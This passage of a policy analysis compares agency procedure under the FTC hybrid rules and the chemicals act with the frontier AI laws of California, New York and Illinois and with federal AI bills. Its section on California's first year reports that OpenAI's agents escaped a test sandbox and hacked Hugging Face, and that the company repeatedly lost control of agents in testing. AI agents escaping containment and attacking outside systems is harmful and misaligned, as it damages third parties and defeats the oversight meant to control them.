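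The FTC also tried to use powers that did not carry the hybrid requirements. In 2021 it revived its claim that it could make competition rules by ordinary notice and comment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce maintains that Congress never gave the agency that authority, and in 2024 a federal judge in Texas agreed and set aside the FTC's ban on most non-compete agreements. For a rule on car dealers, the FTC relied on a different statute and skipped the advance notice. The Fifth Circuit struck that rule down in 2025, holding that the agency's power to issue it came from section 18.

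The FTC had more success when it followed the hybrid procedure, finishing a rule against impersonating businesses and government bodies in March 2024, a little over two years after its advance notice. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) reports that the agency has since completed 14 enforcement actions over impersonation, which brought consumers more than $80 million.

### The click-to-cancel decision

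The FTC's existing subscription rule dates from 1973 and covers plans like the old book clubs, which announced each book and sent it unless the member declined. It does not cover automatic renewals or free trials that turn into paid subscriptions. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) estimates that about 25 sellers are subject to the 1973 rule.

In October 2019 the FTC published an advance notice about updating the rule and received 17 comments. In April 2023 it proposed extending the rule to all subscriptions. The final rule, passed by three votes to two and published in November 2024, required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The process took just over five years, close to the average Lubbers found.

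Because this was an amendment to an existing rule, the FTC needed to publish the two analyses only if it expected an effect on the economy of at least $100 million a year. It estimated a smaller effect because most sellers already did some of what the rule required, so it published no preliminary analysis.

An administrative law judge examined that estimate at hearings in early 2024. With about 106,000 businesses affected, an average cost of roughly $940 each would bring the total to $100 million. The judge calculated that the total would exceed that amount unless each business needed fewer than 23 hours of professional help at the lowest rates, which she thought unrealistic. She also saw a contradiction in the FTC's position, because if almost every business already complied, the abuses could hardly be as widespread as the agency said.

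The FTC acknowledged the judge's finding and published a final analysis with the rule, but did not publish a preliminary one. Industry groups sued, and on 8 July 2025, six days before the compliance deadline, the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The court held that the agency had to give the public a preliminary analysis once the judge had made her finding, and could have reissued the proposal with one.

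The FTC argued that the mistake was harmless because even its lowest estimate of the benefits was seven times its highest estimate of the costs. The judges replied that companies had lost a chance to argue for less burdensome alternatives, which might have mattered because the vote was so close. The challengers only had to raise enough doubt about whether their comments would have had some effect. This standard is easier to meet than the Clean Air Act's "substantial likelihood" test, so such an omission is more likely to lead a court to overturn an FTC rule than an EPA rule.

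The law also bars courts from reviewing the quality of the FTC's analyses and lets them intervene only if the agency has prepared none at all. A thin preliminary analysis might therefore have protected the rule from this objection. The judges worried that excusing the omission would encourage the agency to avoid the requirement with unrealistically low estimates. They did not decide whether the rule was too broad.

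By then the FTC's chairman was Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the rule. Mondaq's *FTC Reopens Negative Option Marketing Rulemaking* (2026) quotes his May 2025 testimony that the agency protects consumers better by winning cases than by spending years writing and defending a rule. The FTC nevertheless published a new advance notice in March 2026, asking whether to bring back parts of the rule. It had first taken this step more than six years earlier, and by November it had apparently proposed nothing further.

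Meanwhile the FTC has continued to bring subscription cases, suing Amazon, Adobe, Uber and Instacart, among others, and in autumn 2026 the restaurant software company Toast. A 2010 statute on online subscriptions strengthens these cases because breaking it carries the same penalties as breaking an FTC rule. Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion. Other governments have also acted. *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) describes New York City's requirement that cancelling be as easy as signing up.

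The agency also continues to use policy statements and guidance. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which companies that secretly use personal data to set prices could face charges, according to the Associated Press' *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (2026). In September it invited businesses to ask for rulings on unclear points in existing rules. Ohlhausen and Del Priore (2026), in *Contact Lens Rule's Evolution Steers FTC Guidance Program*, note that these rulings do not have to wait for full notice and comment. A successor could quickly withdraw them, as with other guidance.

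### Protection from overreach or a disabled agency

Wilson and the Chamber of Commerce think the procedures work as Congress intended, by making it hard for a few commissioners to regulate most of the economy. The subscription case partly supports them, since the hearing exposed a cost estimate that an independent judge found implausible. But the court struck the rule down without deciding whether it was a bad one. If the FTC's own figures were even roughly right, consumers lost much more from the decision than businesses saved.

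Lubbers thinks the procedures have disabled the agency. An official study ordered by the 1975 act concluded that the procedures were "not an effective means of controlling an agency's discretion". They also make it hard to keep old rules useful, as the book-club rule shows. But the FTC completed the impersonation rule and, in 2024, a rule on fake reviews, which counts against the idea that the procedures make new rules impossible. Walters was right that much depends on whether the commissioners want to make rules, but the car dealer and subscription rules failed because commissioners who wanted them left out steps that Congress had added in 1980.

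The procedures were much less useful to anyone who wanted the FTC to regulate. Neither act set a general deadline for new rules or gave consumers a practical way to force the agency to write one. Four of the six proceedings that Lubbers lists as abandoned apparently ended without a formal notice. The FTC must use the hybrid procedure to repeal a rule as well as to make one, which helped older rules survive. But commissioners who opposed new rules could stop working on them.

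A coalition that feared lax future regulators would therefore have gained little from the 1975 and 1980 acts beyond protection for rules already in force. When Congress later wanted rules on telemarketing, children's privacy and contact lenses, it ordered the FTC to write them and exempted them from the hybrid procedure. The agency finished each rule within seven months of proposing it.

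## The Toxic Substances Control Act and the burden of proof

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals that other environmental laws did not cover. Congress set different rules for chemicals already on sale and for new ones. To restrict an existing chemical, the EPA had to find that it posed an "unreasonable risk" and then write a rule through a process that included hearings and cross-examination. Courts could review whether substantial evidence supported the rule. The chemical stayed on sale in the meantime. The agency also had trouble getting evidence. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* explained in 2013 that companies did not have to provide data on toxicity and exposure, and that the EPA had to show that a chemical posed certain risks before it could demand the data.

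A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before it started. It could then go ahead unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency made a formal decision on about 20 per cent of these notices. It dropped the rest from review, and those chemicals could go on sale.

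New drugs face a stricter rule, since a company may not sell one until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

| Product | What the law requires | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chemical | The EPA must show unreasonable risk before restricting it | It stays on sale |
| New chemical, 1976–2016 | The company must give 90 days' notice | It goes on sale |
| New chemical, since 2016 | The company must give notice and wait for an EPA finding | It stays off the market |
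| New drug | The company must submit evidence and obtain approval | It stays off the market |

In a doctoral thesis that covered both the chemicals act and the drug laws, McCubbins (1983) proposed that such choices depend largely on the industry's structure and on what the interest groups involved want. Chemical manufacturers already had tens of thousands of products on sale in 1976, so they had much to gain from a rule that left existing products alone.

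### The asbestos ban

The EPA announced in 1979 that it might use the act against asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral that causes lung cancer and other diseases. After a panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, the agency concluded in 1986 that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure, and proposed options ranging from warning labels to a complete ban. It then spent more than two years updating its data, taking comments and letting opponents cross-examine most of its witnesses. In 1989 it issued a final rule that banned most asbestos products in three stages. The EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

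Manufacturers and others sued. The act told the EPA to control an unreasonable risk "using the least burdensome requirements", and listed the possible measures in order of severity, with a ban as the most severe. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit read this list as requiring the EPA to start with the mildest measure, work out its costs and benefits, and show that it would leave too much risk before moving to the next. The agency had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation, and the five versions of the ban it considered differed only in their dates.

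The judges also objected to the EPA's figures. The agency had counted lives saved only up to 2000 and treated later ones as an unmeasured extra benefit, although asbestos diseases often appear long after exposure. By its own estimates, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. Banning asbestos shingles would save about a third of one life, at $72 million to $106 million per life.

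The EPA had also failed to properly compare asbestos with its substitutes. It acknowledged that making plastic pipe might carry a similar cancer risk, and there was credible evidence that older cars would brake less well with asbestos-free parts. The agency had also disclosed an important method of estimating exposure only after the hearings closed, when nobody could challenge it.

Several of these were real faults, but the rule as a whole looks more cost-effective than its worst parts. Dividing the total cost by the lower estimate of lives saved gives roughly $3 million to $5 million per life. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA expected to prevent, and the judges thought the agency's work on them was the most impressive in the rule. They still rejected that part of the ban because the agency had not properly evaluated milder measures or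 studied the substitutes. A regulator with good evidence that a product was dangerous could therefore still lose because it lacked evidence about its other options.

The court did let the EPA ban products that companies had already stopped making. The agency soon had to ask which products those were (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992).

### How little the EPA used its power

Rothschild (2024) writes that after the 1991 decision, the EPA never again tried to use the act to prohibit a chemical's use, which was true until Congress revised the act in 2016. In 2009, GAO counted only five existing chemicals that the agency had restricted since 1976. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) gives a total of nine, which presumably includes new chemicals.

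The EPA rarely used this power even well before it lost in court. It had regulated four existing chemicals by 1984, according to an earlier GAO report, so the court decision cannot explain most of the pattern. The report also cites a lack of resources, as the agency had identified 60 chemicals that might need controls but expected to consider only a few each year. The agency also preferred to use other environmental laws where it could. But the burden of proof made each case expensive, and the asbestos decision suggested that even ten years of work might not meet it.

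### The bargain of 2016

Congress rewrote much of the act in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome" and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, as Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025) explains. The agency still considers cost when it chooses how to control the risk.

GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) describes the new deadlines. The EPA has three years to evaluate an existing chemical, with a possible six-month extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose a rule within a year and finish it within two, though it can extend both deadlines. When it completes an evaluation, it must generally start another. For new chemicals, the EPA must make a finding on every notice before manufacture begins. It has 90 days to do so and can extend that by up to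 90 more. It may charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of the cost of carrying out the act.

These changes answered the critics' main complaints, that the agency worked too slowly and could not use the powers it had. Industry also had reasons to accept them. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, link the end of the old act partly to new chemical programmes in Europe and in American states. Companies that sell nationally usually prefer one federal rule to many state ones. The 2016 negotiations therefore included a major dispute over whether federal action should override state law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* (2026).

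Under the Act, states generally cannot impose new restrictions on a chemical while the EPA evaluates it, but they regain that freedom if the agency misses its deadline. This gives manufacturers, as well as environmental groups, a reason to want the EPA to finish on time. In 2026 the agency missed such a deadline, and states became free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals.

### What happened to the deadlines

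The EPA finished only one of its first ten evaluations of existing chemicals by the June 2020 deadline. The others were two to seven months late. By the end of 2022 it had proposed a rule for just one of the ten, asbestos, and the proposal was four months late.

A change of administration added to the delay. The first Trump administration assumed that workers used protective equipment and judged each use of a chemical separately. In 2021 the Biden administration dropped that assumption, began judging each chemical as a whole and reopened finished evaluations. Officials told GAO that this contributed to the missed deadlines, but that leaving the evaluations unchanged would have protected people less and invited lawsuits.

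If the EPA misses a deadline, the existing chemical is not automatically restricted, but outsiders can sue the agency. The EPA is under court order to complete ten evaluations by 31 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). The ability to sue is an advantage over the Federal Trade Commission's procedure, which gave consumers no practical way to make the commission act.

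Between 2017 and 2022, the EPA typically finished fewer than 10 per cent of its new chemical reviews within 90 days. Its regulations let companies voluntarily suspend the review period, and almost all of them did when a review ran past 90 days, so the agency does not regard these reviews as late. Companies presumably agree to the suspension because refusing could bring a restrictive order based on incomplete information.

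On 1 June 2026, 571 new-chemical submissions were pending, down from 584 in January. Early in the year, the American Chemistry Council, a trade association, reported that 307 of 446 full notices had been pending for a year or more. The Environmental Defense Fund responds that companies are responsible for most of the delays. The EPA's July 2025 count only partly supports this. Of 436 pending notices, 145 were waiting for the company to supply information or sign an order, and the other 291 were with the agency.

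The EPA mainly blames a shortage of staff. The duty to make a finding on every notice increased its workload about fivefold, while its budget for the act stayed nearly level for six years. In mid-2022 the division that reviews new chemicals had two human health assessors. The first fee rule brought in only about 13 per cent of estimated costs, and the agency itself called that estimate artificially low. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the programme under President Biden, told a Senate committee in March 2026 that about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left in the past year, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026). At the same hearing Richard Engler, speaking for chemical companies, blamed vague wording in the statute, which leads the agency to find that nearly every new chemical "may" pose an unreasonable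 risk.

Congress has not settled the dispute. It postponed amending the act and extended the EPA's power to charge fees only until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). A legislature can thus impose a duty on an agency by statute and leave funding for that duty to later majorities.

The duty to make a finding also left the EPA wide discretion over what to find. The share of completed notices that led to unrestricted approval fell from 66 per cent in fiscal year 2019, under the first Trump administration, to 14 per cent in 2023, under President Biden. The second Trump administration has also restricted most new chemicals, so party alone does not explain the difference.

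### Asbestos and solvents after 2025

In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported or used. It gave some industries years to comply. The rule came more than three years after the agency finished its evaluation.

In June 2025 the new administration asked the Fifth Circuit to pause lawsuits against the chrysotile asbestos rule while the EPA reconsidered parts of it. An official estimated that a new rulemaking would take at least 30 months because the office had other rules to finish under statutory and court-ordered deadlines, according to Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025). Three weeks later the EPA dropped the plan and said it might issue guidance on workplace protection instead, as Mondaq's *EPA Withdraws Motion To Hold Asbestos Case In Abeyance*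 (2025) reports. By June 2026 it was defending the rule in court. A 30-month rulemaking would have taken up most of the time left in the presidential term, though the agency did not give this as its reason for dropping the plan.

On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed the lawsuits for lack of standing. The trade associations did not submit timely evidence that the rule injured any of their members, and the unions and health groups showed only a general risk of more exposure. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) notes that the judges did not decide whether the rule was lawful, so it stays in force.

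On 15 September 2026, another panel of the same court struck down the 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers. According to the National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* (2026), the judges held that the EPA must assess each use of a chemical separately, consider evidence that workers wear protective equipment, look seriously at feasible alternatives to a ban, and provide substantial evidence that a ban is necessary. Congress had removed the "least burdensome" test but kept the substantial evidence standard and the instruction to regulate only "to the extent necessary". The court used these to restore much of the old burden. Yet even the first Trump administration's evaluation had found unreasonable risks in 47 of the solvent's 53 uses.

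A different part of the act instead orders the EPA to restrict certain chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit sent back a rule on one of them, a flame retardant, because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated. So the same standard of review can count against a decision not to regulate if the statute makes regulation the default.

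### What each burden costs

Requiring the regulator to prove harm makes inaction more likely, while requiring the firm to obtain a finding before releasing a product makes delay more likely. This applies to AI models as well as solvents.

When the regulator has the burden of proof, the people exposed to a chemical bear the consequences of the regulator's mistakes and lack of time. Some asbestos products stayed legal for more than thirty years after the first ban failed. But the burden also protects companies and their customers from expensive bans that do little good, and from bans that replace one carcinogen with another.

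When a firm needs a finding from the agency before it can proceed, the process can burden it heavily even if the agency rarely refuses. The EPA completed reviews of 2,299 new-chemical notices between June 2016 and July 2025. It issued orders keeping only 23 chemicals off the market, and a court later overturned nine of those orders. Companies withdrew another 473 notices. In a survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association of chemical manufacturers, 70 per cent of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. The association published the survey while lobbying for faster reviews, and companies with complaints were probably the most likely to answer.

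According to *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, a study of drug approval, companies decide what to submit partly by guessing how the regulator will respond, and this may affect what they research in the first place. A count of refusals and delays in an agency's records therefore leaves out any loss from products that companies never tried to develop.

The chemicals act applies both burdens at once. A new chemical must wait for a finding even if it is safer than the one it would replace, while the old chemical stays on sale until the EPA can justify restricting it. Mondaq's *GAO WatchBlog Item Looks at Earlier Report on EPA's New Chemicals Program* quotes GAO's warning that delay could give existing chemicals an advantage "at the expense of potentially safer new chemicals".

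## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois let a developer release a new model without waiting for an official decision, whereas a company must wait for a federal finding before it makes a new chemical. The laws require developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. They leave most enforcement to each state's attorney general.

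California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it, and signed the changes in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, but the main safety duties begin a year later.

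### What developers must do

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

Large developers must publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, limit catastrophic risks and protect their models from theft. Catastrophic risks include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

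The laws penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but they set no minimum standard of safety. A developer that finds its framework too strict can change it without official approval, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### What the laws require of public bodies

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
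| Agency | Office of Emergency Services; Department of Technology for definitions | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
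| Power to make rules | Only to accept federal incident-reporting standards | Broad, including new reporting duties | No general power |
| Who can change the definitions | Legislature, after yearly state recommendations | Legislature | Legislature |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
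| Agency's yearly report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

In all three states, a developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

California has the most formal process for keeping definitions up to date. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions of frontier models and developers still fit the technology. It must consider the views of academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and favour definitions that outsiders can verify. It then sends its recommendations to the Legislature, which does not have to respond. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), an earlier bill, would have given a state department a similar task. The Illinois law that passed only calls for the emergency agency to include any recommended changes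 in its yearly report, and New York's law does much the same.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, gives the new office power to issue the rules it needs to carry out the Act. The office may also require developers to report or publish more than the Act does. The Act sets no special procedure for these rules, so the state's general administrative procedure act would apply.

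Illinois relies more on auditors than on rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to check whether the developer has met its publication duties and followed its framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

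### How a hostile successor could weaken the laws

Legislators wrote developers' duties into the laws instead of leaving them to agency rules, so a successor could not cancel them without a new statute. A successor who opposed the duties could undermine them only through neglect. An attorney general could do the most damage this way, because nobody else can seek the main penalties and none of the three laws requires her to investigate a complaint or explain why she has not.

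Voters in all three states elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so a hostile governor could not order her to drop a case. The governor's appointees could still make her job harder. In California and New York, incident reports go to an agency under the governor, which can choose whether to pass them on to her. If it withheld them, she would have to learn of an incident some other way before she could issue a subpoena. Illinois developers must send the reports to both the emergency agency and the attorney general.

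In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports, but SB 53 sets no standard for the review and requires no action afterwards. A hostile director could have one official read the reports and send the Legislature a page of totals each year. SB 53 charges developers no fees, so the work also depends on the ordinary state budget. The Department of Technology could recommend each year that the law's definitions stay the same, even after developers had learned to build dangerous models with less computation.

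A hostile governor of New York could leave the new office almost empty, because the RAISE Act does not say how many staff it must have or what expertise they need. Developers pay the office's costs, which should protect it from the shortage of money that slowed the EPA's chemical reviews, but they pay only for what it spends, which would be very little if it had few staff. The office could also decline to make any rules, and agree to let developers report on their internal models less often than every three months. It would need a new rulemaking to repeal an earlier administration's rules, but it could withdraw guidance without one. The department has used guidance to set the deadline for quarterly risk summaries at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

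In Illinois, a hostile successor could accept thin audits. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and to have "demonstrated competence", but it does not define either phrase for frontier AI, and no public body approves the auditors. A developer could choose a firm that read a few documents, found that the company had "substantially complied" and signed the report. The attorney general could argue in court that this was not a real audit, but one hostile to the law would not. Even a willing successor might struggle to improve the audits, because the agency has no general power to set standards by rule.

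The Illinois agency can also name federal laws or guidance that developers may follow instead of the state's law, by listing them on its website. A federal standard qualifies only if its reporting and audit requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A hostile agency could interpret "substantially equivalent" loosely. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting, and their agencies must adopt a regulation first.

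A hostile successor in one state would achieve less than these examples suggest, because the largest developers are usually subject to all three laws. If Illinois stopped enforcing its law, New York could still penalise a company for breaking the same framework. Congress could remove this protection by overriding all three laws.

The legislators may have seen little need to protect their laws better, since Democrats held the governorship and both houses in each state when the laws passed. In de Figueiredo's insulation game, a group with good electoral prospects gives up little for such protection. Compromise is at least as likely to explain why the laws were not better protected. Hochul objected that New York's original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements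 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports, and the final version is much closer to California's.

### What an overzealous successor could do

New York's office has the most room to overreach. It could require developers to publish detailed test results or report far more incidents, then charge them for the staff who read the reports. The RAISE Act doesn't cap these charges, and only a few companies share them.

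The office could not openly turn registration into a licence. A developer has to file a disclosure statement and pay its share, and the Act gives the office no power to refuse registration because a model seems dangerous. The office also cannot lower the computation or revenue thresholds by rule, so it could not extend the heaviest duties to small companies. It can, however, decide what the disclosure statement must contain, and an aggressive office might keep rejecting statements as incomplete.

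The Illinois agency has the same power over disclosure statements and can change the form on its website. California's Office of Emergency Services can do very little to burden developers.

An overzealous attorney general is probably a greater risk for developers. The laws set penalties per violation but do not define how to count violations, so a prosecutor could treat several doubtful sentences in one safety report as separate misleading statements. Developers have a defence if they made a statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Older laws also remain in force, and an attorney general can use them to bring broader claims.

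### Who could go to court

Developers could easily challenge a new rule or a penalty in state court. They could also raise constitutional objections, as xAI did in December 2025 when it sued to block another California law, which requires developers to disclose their training data. xAI called that law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

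People who think enforcement is too lax have fewer options. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, and in California only the attorney general can recover penalties. State courts can generally order officials to carry out a clear duty, such as producing a yearly report, but not tell them how to use their discretion. An advocacy group might therefore get a court to order California's Department of Technology to deliver its recommendations, but the court could not dictate their content.

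Employees have more protection in California. Those responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Employees don't need the attorney general to bring these lawsuits, so they could still sue under a hostile attorney general. Illinois also forbids retaliation, while New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower provisions of its own.

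### California's first year

In February 2026, a few weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called The Midas Project made the first public allegation of a violation, accusing OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have followed. The Midas Project had no way to make the state respond or to learn whether it had.

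A much more serious case followed on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped an isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company.

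Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint states that about 700 agents took part in the attack over two and a half days, and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

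Neither claim is brought under SB 53. Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the older law of public nuisance. SB 53's definitions may explain why. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and an intrusion into one company's servers would probably not qualify. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself seems to have seen a gap in the law. In August it asked for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for attacks on outsiders' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

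The older laws also allow remedies beyond penalties. SB 53 provides only for penalties when a developer breaks its safety duties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The penalties he seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, but a different way of counting violations could produce a much larger sum.

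In California, the attorney general's willingness to act has so far mattered more than the new statute, SB 53. Bonta had been building up his office's expertise on AI since at least February, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. But SB 53 would not stop a successor from disbanding that team or dropping the case. Others are trying to avoid depending on one official. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* that a public-interest law group filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack.

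Even a willing attorney general has had trouble getting information. When Bonta sued OpenAI, his office complained that the company had not answered its "detailed questions" about other attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The public knows even less, because SB 53 keeps individual incident reports confidential. The state's first yearly summary, which will omit companies' names, is due in 2027.

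### New York's preparations

In September 2026 New York appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He is the first full-time employee of the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, which will administer the law. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law and that the office would hire more people in the following months. On 17 November the attorney general announced a separate unit for AI enforcement.

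In November the state also opened an online portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. At the same time it launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so it could keep some expertise available if a later governor let the office shrink, but the RAISE Act does not require the state to use the centre.

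A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against a company that failed to register. The RAISE Act allows the office to charge such a company $1,000 a day after a hearing, in addition to its unpaid share of the costs. The daily charge adds up to $365,000 over a year, less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of any company that has to register.

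## Bills in Congress for a federal AI regulator

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law regulating frontier AI, but its members had put forward three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies mostly on outside reviewers, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. If any of these passed in the next two years, a president who opposes most AI regulation would choose the new regulator's leaders.

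### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. They will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). President Trump, who has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry" (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026), stays in office until January 2029. To override his veto, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

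The theory suggests that Democrats in Congress have the strongest immediate reason to constrain the regulator, because Trump's appointees would run it first. They should want deadlines and duties that a reluctant official cannot ignore. But they also have a reason not to hamper the agency too much, since a Democrat may be president from 2029. Republicans who worry about overregulation can trust the agency for two years but perhaps not afterwards, so they should want hearings, a burden of proof on the government and narrow grounds for blocking a model. A bill that satisfied both parties might contain a lot of procedure.

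Democrats in Congress resemble the state legislators in de Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh's study who faced a Republican governor. But they lack a supermajority, so they cannot set the terms alone.

None of this shows what the sponsors intend. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that "no industry gets to police itself", and Maloy, a Republican, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework". Both are talking about controlling companies, not later officials, though the same deadline or audit could constrain both.

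The outgoing Congress has openly bound later administrations in another field. Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026) describes a bill on environmental permits that the House sent to Trump on 1 December. Its most controversial provisions include limits on the government's power to revoke permits that previous administrations granted. Fourteen Democratic senators voted for the bill, perhaps partly because such limits protect projects that either party has approved.

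### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Trahan and a Republican colleague, Jay Obernolte, released in June 2026. They introduced it as a separate bill on 23 July. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. The July version is therefore the best guide to the bill's procedures, though some may have changed since.

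The bill covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states use. These companies would have to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government would license the verifiers and could revoke their licences. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed this approach to oversight and campaigns for it, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

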